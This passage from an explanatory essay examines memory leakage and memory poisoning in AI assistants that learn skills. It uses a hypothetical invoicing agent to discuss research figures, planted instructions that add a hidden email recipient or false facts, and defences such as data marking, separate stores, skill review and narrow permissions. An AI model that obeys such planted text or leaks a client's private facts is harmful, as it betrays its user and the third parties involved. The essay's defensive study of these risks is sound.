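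The recipient, dates and total are correct, so the email passes every check in Dana's program. The statement about Eastgate is true, and Dana was entitled to know it. But Eastgate's finance manager shared it so that Dana could arrange a late payment, which doesn't involve Norwood. Marta would also have good reason to wonder what Dana's agent tells other clients about Norwood.

### Tests of leakage from memory

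In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models share such facts only where appropriate. They created ten fictional people with about 147 facts each, on subjects such as health, money and legal trouble. Eight models then wrote messages on each person's behalf to recipients such as doctors, landlords and banks. For each message, some facts were necessary and others were inappropriate to share.

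The main measure is the share of a person's sensitive facts that a model revealed to an unsuitable recipient at least once across all tasks, with five attempts at each. GPT-4o revealed 15%, GPT-5 revealed 25%, Claude Sonnet 4 revealed 44%, and Qwen-3 32B revealed 69%. GPT-4o also left out more than half of the facts its messages needed, so its low rate came partly from sharing less of everything.

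Small risks add up with use. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the sensitive facts after one task and 9.6% after 40, with one attempt at each. If each of Dana's weekly emails had an independent 1% chance of mentioning Eastgate's cash problem, the chance that at least one would do so within a year is:

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.41

Models were better at choosing the right subject than at choosing the right details within it. In messages to a college financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial facts, but over five attempts it revealed 14% of the financial facts that the office didn't need. In one published example, a message to a hospital emergency department mentioned a bonus that the patient's employer was withholding.

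Stricter privacy instructions made GPT-5 reveal fewer sensitive facts, but also leave out more necessary facts. Adding sensitive facts to the memory increased the leaks without making the messages more complete. An assistant that keeps months of summaries to find quarterly routines would have the same problem.

The people were fictional, and GPT-5 classified which facts were suitable for each recipient. The researchers kept only clear-cut cases. They counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it in full, so the test misses hints and partial disclosures. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

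Later work found the same conflict in office tasks. *CI-Work*, a 2026 test of workplace agents, reports violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%, and the agents that did their tasks better often leaked more. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) suggests that one cause is further training to make a model more helpful, which can also make it reveal private details unprompted, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

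According to Tarre, OpenAI suggests pausing Computer History or leaving out any app that holds private details about health, money or personal life. For Dana, that would include the accounting website, and without it the assistant can't learn the invoice job.

### Labelling the source of each memory

An assistant can label each memory with its source, such as "Dana typed this" or "from a website Dana had open". It can then apply a rule that text from a website may help answer a question but may never add a step to a skill.

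Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* found in 2025 that ChatGPT's record of recent chats contained everything the user had typed but none of ChatGPT's replies. The blog's author suspected that including the replies would have taken up too much space and made prompt injection a significant risk. Computer History collects text from whole apps, so it would need to label the events before a summary mixes Dana's words with a stranger's.

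A correct source label doesn't make the content trustworthy. Somebody could break into Marta's mailbox or leave a comment on a respected website. Chen and colleagues also point out that a poisoned skill does come from the user's own assistant, so it would pass a check on who wrote it.

They tried a stricter rule that let a pattern become a skill only if at least three independent users supported it. The rule blocked all 25 planted patterns, but they tested it on only one harmless pattern, so the number of good skills it would block is unknown. On Dana's computer it would block everything, because she is the only user. The closest equivalent there is to require that Dana has carried out each step herself, on several different days.

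### Separating data from instructions

Another defence is to mark outside text as data and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. Pulipaka and colleagues put markers around outside documents and told models not to form memories from them. GPT-5.5 then stored 5% of false preferences, down from almost 100%, and Claude and Gemini stored none, but GPT-5.4 still stored 70% and DeepSeek 79%.

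Attackers can also adapt. With a different defence, a refined set of instructions, Kimi K2.6 stored 6% of false preferences. When the researchers adapted the attack to those instructions, it stored 65%.

OpenAI describes several layers of protection, including training models to recognise untrusted instructions, automatic monitoring, and checks on links. But in October 2025 its head of security called prompt injection an unsolved problem, in a statement quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because a determined attacker will look for the other 1%. If an attacker targeted 10,000 people, a filter that stopped 99% of attacks would still let about 100 through.

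False information is harder to filter than instructions. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as commands to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. A false notice that Norwood has a new finance contact contains no instruction, so an assistant that ignored every planted instruction could still treat it as true.

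A stronger version separates the parts of the system as well as the text. Chen and colleagues mention CaMeL, a 2025 design that keeps untrusted data away from the part that decides what to do and limits where information may go. In Dana's job, one model could read her emails and return only the invoice numbers of disputed invoices. The part that sends the totals would never receive the text of the emails. A planted message could still get an invoice wrongly listed as disputed, which Dana might catch, but it couldn't add a recipient.

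### A separate memory for each client

If the agent has access only to Norwood's memories when it writes to Marta, it can't mention Eastgate's cash problem. Storing each client's memories separately also keeps an instruction planted in Norwood's material out of work for other clients. Embrace The Red suggested a similar separation for ChatGPT, using several profiles or isolated projects. Separate stores are safer than grouping memories by subject within one prompt, where the model still receives everything and has to choose what to leave out.

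The hard part is sorting the memories by client. A summary of ten minutes' work may cover both clients if Dana switched between them, so the software would have to separate each client's events before writing the summary. Some memories, such as how she likes her spreadsheets laid out, are useful for every client. These need a shared store, but anything private or planted that gets into it can reach every client.

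Separate stores also don't prevent leaks within one client's material. Dana's company may have internal notes on Norwood, such as the lowest price it would accept. Those notes belong in Norwood's store, but Marta must never see them.

### Reviewing new skills

Dana can read a half-page skill in a minute before it runs, but by then the assistant has rewritten the planted text. *SkillJack* (2026) found that turning experience into a skill can make planted content look clean while preserving the action the attacker wanted. A quick look can also miss a lot, as it did when paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands.

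The assistant could make the review easier by showing how often Dana had done each step:

```
Export Norwood's invoices            12 of 12 Mondays
Put them in the weekly spreadsheet   12 of 12 Mondays
Email the totals to Marta            11 of 12 Mondays
Send a copy to another address        0 of 12 Mondays
```

Ordinary code should do the counting, using Dana's own clicks and typing. She would probably question the last line. The skill may contain useful steps she has never done, such as an extra check on the total, but she can approve those one at a time.

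This display wouldn't show a change within a familiar step, such as a false address for Marta, unless it also compared the details. If the agent revises its own skills, Dana should review every later change in the same form. Dash and colleagues warn that Hermes treats every step that runs without an error as confirmed, so a planted step can become more firmly established each time it runs.

### Narrow access

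Limits on access work even if nobody recognises the planted text. If the mail system lets the agent send only to Marta's exact address, the copy to the stranger won't go out, even though the skill contains the step and Dana has approved it. For a job that runs unattended, such limits are the strongest of the five defences.

It doesn't control what the agent writes to Marta. The line about Eastgate would go to an approved recipient, in the one email the agent may send that week. The agent also needs to read Dana's email to look for disputes, so a stranger can still get text to the agent by emailing her.

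A fixed template would close most of this gap. In weeks when the agent sends the email without asking, the software could fill in only the dates and the total, and attach a spreadsheet built from Norwood's export. The agent would add no sentences of its own. If Marta asked about paying late, the agent would leave the question for Dana, who could answer it in a minute without mentioning Eastgate.
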